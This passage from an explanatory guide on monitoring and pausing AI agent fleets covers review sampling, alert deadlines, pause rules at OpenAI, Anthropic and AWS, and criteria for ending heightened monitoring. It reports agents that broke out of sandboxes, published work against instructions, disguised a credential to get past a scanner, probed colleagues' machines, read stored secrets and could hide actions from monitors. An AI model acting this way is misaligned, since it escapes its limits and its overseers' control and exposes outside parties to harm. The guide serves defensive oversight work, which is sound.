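These ranges are too wide to show week-to-week trends. A rise from one violation to three in the next sample of 1,000 could be due to chance. If the underlying rate hasn't changed and two equal samples contain four violations in total, the second sample will contain three or more of them 31% of the time. The team should combine several samples before claiming that the repair has helped or failed.

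Random review is also a poor way to catch a single serious event, because a 5% sample has a 5% chance of including the session where it happened. If 20 sessions contain violations, the chance of including at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If 700 agents had each left evidence in a separate session, the sample would include about 35 of those sessions. Random review therefore works much better when agents have divided the work and left evidence in many sessions.

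Reading 1,000 sessions at 45 minutes each would take 750 hours, more than four months of one person's time. A model can do the first reading, but the estimate has to allow for its mistakes. If the model recognises only 80% of violations, the estimated total based on the one it found is 25 instead of 20. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, a person has to remove about 10 false findings from the sample before anyone calculates a total.

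A team can learn more from the same number of reviews by reading a larger share of the sessions that resemble the incident. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 sessions included outside requests. The team reads 500 of those and 500 of the other 18,000, and finds four violations in the first group and none in the second. The estimated total is 16 violations (4/500 × 2,000). If the team ignored the different sampling rates, it would calculate 80 (4/1,000 × 20,000), which is five times as high. The estimate of 16 is still very uncertain because the second group could still contain more than 100 violations, even though the team found none in the 500 sessions it read.

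## Who responds to an alert, and when can heightened monitoring end?

An alert is useful only if someone is responsible for it and has the power to stop the agent. *Deployment corrections* (2023) explored contingency plans for when a developer's pre-release safety work falls short. An operator of agents needs a similar plan that sets out how severe each kind of alert is, who is responsible for it, how soon that person must act and what they may pause.

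### From an alert to a pause

Microsoft allows 15 minutes to classify an incident and appoint an incident commander, the person in charge of the response. It then sets a deadline for each level of severity:

| Severity | Meaning | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | An agent has harmed people or systems, or is doing so now | 1 hour | An unauthorised payment |
| **High** | An agent has bypassed a policy and could cause harm | 4 hours | A successful prompt injection |
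| **Medium** | An agent is behaving oddly, with no confirmed harm | 24 hours | Unexpected tool calls |
| **Low** | A setting is wrong, with no effect on users | 1 week | A misconfigured rule |

The longer deadlines look too generous for capable agents. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert, so a response at a four-hour deadline would have come too late. Early warnings also tend to be rated "medium" because nobody has confirmed any harm yet. Under these deadlines, the response to the port sweep of 27 June could have waited a day.

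OpenAI plans to base severity on what the agent tries to do. Its proposed triggers include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of another organisation's security. OpenAI was still developing these triggers when it published its technical report in August. They seem a better guide than confirmed harm, because a team can apply them before it knows the outcome.

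Each alert should have one named owner and a backup. If an alert goes to a whole team, everyone may assume that someone else is reading it. The owner should be able to pause a session, a tool or the whole fleet without asking permission. Restarting should require a second person, since a mistaken restart can do more damage than another hour's delay. OpenAI is building software to end an evaluation if nobody responds to a page.

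### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the rules the company adopted after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. The most serious alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

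The rule's main strength is that it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Under the new rule, tracing the 27 June port sweep to an evaluation wouldn't have justified letting the evaluation run, because it didn't show the alert was false. On 19 July, staff would have paused the evaluation by 13:03 even if they had used both half-hours in full. The agents read the secrets an hour and 40 minutes after that.

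The rule works only if such pages are rare. We assumed that reviewing a session in the invented fleet takes 45 minutes, so nobody would finish one before the deadline, and nearly every page would end in a pause. OpenAI reduces this problem by having automated investigators examine the evidence before a person responds. This takes substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the model activity it monitors.

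A short deadline may also encourage people to dismiss alerts. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An operator could require a written reason and a second person's agreement before anyone closes a severe alert as false.

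### Stopping the agent first

Anthropic's classifier for evaluations ends the task before a person looks at it, so nobody has to respond by a deadline. A false alarm wastes one evaluation run, which is a small loss. For training, Anthropic built a modified version designed to avoid rewarding the model for evading the monitor.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations to follow similar practices when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Their monitor should end any run that goes outside the permitted scope and alert a person. The organisations should also confirm beforehand that each challenge has a solution.

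AWS recommends automatic quarantine for agents in ordinary business use. When an anomaly passes a severity threshold, AWS advises the operator to take three steps in order:

1. Save a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials.
3. Notify the systems that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a fallback.

Unless the team revokes the credentials, someone could restart the agent with the same permissions. Taking the snapshot first preserves evidence, but the agent may keep working in the meantime. AWS recommends testing the whole procedure every quarter, and the team should time the snapshot during those tests. If the snapshot takes ten minutes, the team may need to cut the agent's network connection before taking it.

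| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the rules apply** | Training and evaluation of its more capable models with tools | Internal evaluations, with a similar system for higher-risk training | Advice for customers' agents |
| **What stops the agent** | Staff after a page, or automation for some alerts | A classifier, before the tool call runs | Automatic loss of credentials |
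| **How work resumes** | One workload at a time | After new safeguards, with manual review for some environments | After more than one person authorises it |

Automatic stops are better when an agent can do harm in minutes and its work is easy to redo. A person's judgement is more valuable when stopping could itself cause harm, for example if an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's appointments to a new database.

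### Needless pauses and late ones

An operator can compare the two costs before an incident. A pause is worthwhile if:

chance that the alert is real > cost of the pause / damage the pause prevents

Suppose delaying one of the fleet's sessions by an hour costs $50, and pausing an hour earlier prevents $50,000 of damage if the alert is real. The fleet starts about 83 sessions an hour.

| What the team pauses for an hour | Sessions delayed | Cost | Worthwhile if the chance exceeds |
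|---|---|---|---|
| **One session** | 1 | $50 | 0.1% |
| **A tool used in one session in ten** | 8 | $400 | 0.8% |
| **The whole fleet** | 83 | $4,150 | 8.3% |

In the earlier example, a flagged session had a 4% chance of being under attack on an ordinary day. That justifies pausing the session or the tool, but not the fleet. With ten attacked sessions a day, as might happen after an incident, the chance was 31%, which justifies pausing the fleet too. However, the detector raised about 21 flags on an ordinary day, so pausing the tool for an hour after each one would keep it out of use for most of the day. The team would do better to automatically pause only the flagged session and save wider pauses for stronger evidence.

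In the table, every pause prevents the same damage, but pausing one session prevents little if many agents have read the same planted instruction. The operator may also underestimate the damage because outsiders bear much of it, as Hugging Face did.

Pauses can be expensive. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It says meeting its new security standards brought great cost and delays to its research. But late responses leave others exposed for longer. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that an April break-in by an Anthropic model went undetected for about three months. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the problem.

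### How OpenAI paused and restored a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the fullest account of pausing a model's use and later resuming it. It describes limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. This model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped and went back to the user.

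In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them to a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, which pausing the model could not have undone.

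In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and a count of blocked actions would have shown little more than one blocked attempt.

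OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations, because its existing tests had not captured them. It found that better results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in later use. It also trained the model to remember instructions, which its models did less well in long sessions. It made it easier for users to see what the agent had done, and added a trajectory monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Leaving this decision to the user avoids losing work to a false alarm, but users may approve too readily.

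Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them with the new safeguards. The model could react to the safeguards, which isn't possible when a policy is replayed on recorded calls. But it might not attempt the same misbehaviour again, so a clean run didn't prove that a safeguard had worked. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low in severity.

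Some of those judgements are debatable. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without a good reason, trying and failing to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. Neither did much harm, mostly because of luck and other controls. A team that rated severity by what the agent attempted might have kept the model paused for longer.

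OpenAI then restored limited internal access. It had deliberately made the first safeguards conservative, and it kept tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention. That is a good sign, but it's hard to know how strong a sign, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions or the rate of circumvention it would have considered low enough.

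OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in came from evaluations that lacked equivalent monitoring. A quiet period under one set of controls is therefore little evidence about agents running elsewhere without those controls.

### What has to be true before monitoring returns to normal

Heightened monitoring should end when the team has met conditions it wrote down beforehand. Anthropic took this approach in spring 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it returned to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. For a fleet of agents, four criteria cover the main ways a team could go wrong:

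| Criterion | What would satisfy it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| **The cause is fixed and tested** | Someone other than the repairer tries to reproduce the incident and fails | Engineers close the one weakness they know about |
| **The controls work** | They refuse and log every test action, and coverage hasn't fallen | A day without alerts |
| **Counts are near the new baseline** | Daily and weekly counts stay within both their upper and lower limits | A lower total that nobody can explain |
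| **Reviewers have checked enough sessions** | They reach a number chosen from the incident's rate | A date in the calendar |

Agents regained internet access the day after OpenAI's restart on 7 July, which shows why a repair alone is not enough to meet the first criterion. OpenAI tested its repairs much harder after the September escape. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training and evaluation, which the company attacked with its strongest models.

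In those attacks, agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries meant to separate them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route may still exist, but the exercise was far stronger evidence than a week without alerts would have been.

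Independent checks also matter for the second criterion. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A team should treat such a repair as unfinished until someone has retried the original exploit.

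Tests based on the incident can continue after heightened monitoring ends. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests of the behaviour behind its incidents, including a misconfigured hacking challenge that has no permitted solution. The agent has to choose between giving up and breaking the rules, which reveals more about it than an easy task would.

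Different parts of a system can meet the criteria at different times. During a freeze in April, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of its training environments and reinstated those environments only after fixing them. After the summer's incidents, most of its training resumed while some high-risk environments stayed paused for manual review. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. An operator could restore an agent that sorts expense claims weeks before one that browses the web.

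Operators should also write down the argument for each restoration. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation is modeled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries. For most operators, a page or two that addresses the four criteria and names who approved the restart would be enough.

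### How many clean sessions are enough

The number of sessions to review depends on how often the incident behaviour occurred. If it occurs independently in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* sessions are all clean is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A team that finds nothing in *n* sessions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

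Suppose the behaviour occurred in one in 5,000 of the fleet's sessions. The team needs 3 × 5,000 = 15,000 clean sessions to show that the new rate is below the old one. At 2,000 sessions a day, that takes 7.5 days. If review catches only 80% of cases, the team needs 15,000/0.8 = 18,750 sessions, or 9.4 days.

These times assume the team reviews every session. If it reviews one in ten, 9.4 days becomes 94. If a model does the first reading and wrongly flags 1% of the 18,750 sessions, people will still need to check about 188, which will take 141 hours.

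Even if every monitored session is clean, a rate below one in 5,000 isn't necessarily acceptable, because one in 5,000 would mean an incident every two and a half days on this fleet. To show with the same confidence that the behaviour occurs less than once a year, the team would need about three years of clean sessions. For serious harm, confidence has to come mainly from the repair and the attempts to break it.

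If the behaviour returns during the count, the team should find the cause before starting again. If they only reset the counter, they will eventually get a clean run even if the repair did nothing. At the old rate of one session in 5,000, a run of 15,000 clean sessions appears by chance after about 48 days on average.

### When clean sessions mislead

The rule of three gives too much confidence when sessions aren't independent. If the 15,000 sessions are 300 scheduled tasks run 50 times each, and each task either always causes the behaviour or never does, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1% of tasks, which is 50 times as high as the limit of one in 5,000 for independent sessions.

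Violations are even harder to predict when agents can share what they learn. If one agent finds a way out and leaves instructions for others, the number of affected sessions may jump from almost zero to hundreds within days. Thousands of clean sessions before that discovery would be weak evidence about the sessions after it. The team should check for shared files and messages before it relies on the calculation.

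Clean sessions also count only if the behaviour could have occurred in them. If the incident involved research agents and the team has paused them, 15,000 clean sessions from customer-service agents are no evidence that the repair worked. Restoring the research agents at a tenth of their normal traffic would be safer, but collecting the same evidence would take ten times as long. A new model or prompt can make earlier sessions irrelevant, so the count should restart after either change.

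The calculation assumes that an attack is equally likely each day, but an attacker who expects ten days of close monitoring can wait until the eleventh. The team shouldn't announce when heightened monitoring will end, and it can bring back full review for a few days at random in later months. It can also plant its own harmless injections in an isolated copy of the system to test the defence without waiting for a real attack.

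The team should relax one measure at a time, starting with whichever requires the most resources and detects the least, so that it can tell which change caused any later rise in blocked actions or violations. Some measures can stay in place indefinitely. For example, an alert triggered by a single attempt to use the repaired route takes almost no work in a quiet month, and it will still be active if the attacker comes back.
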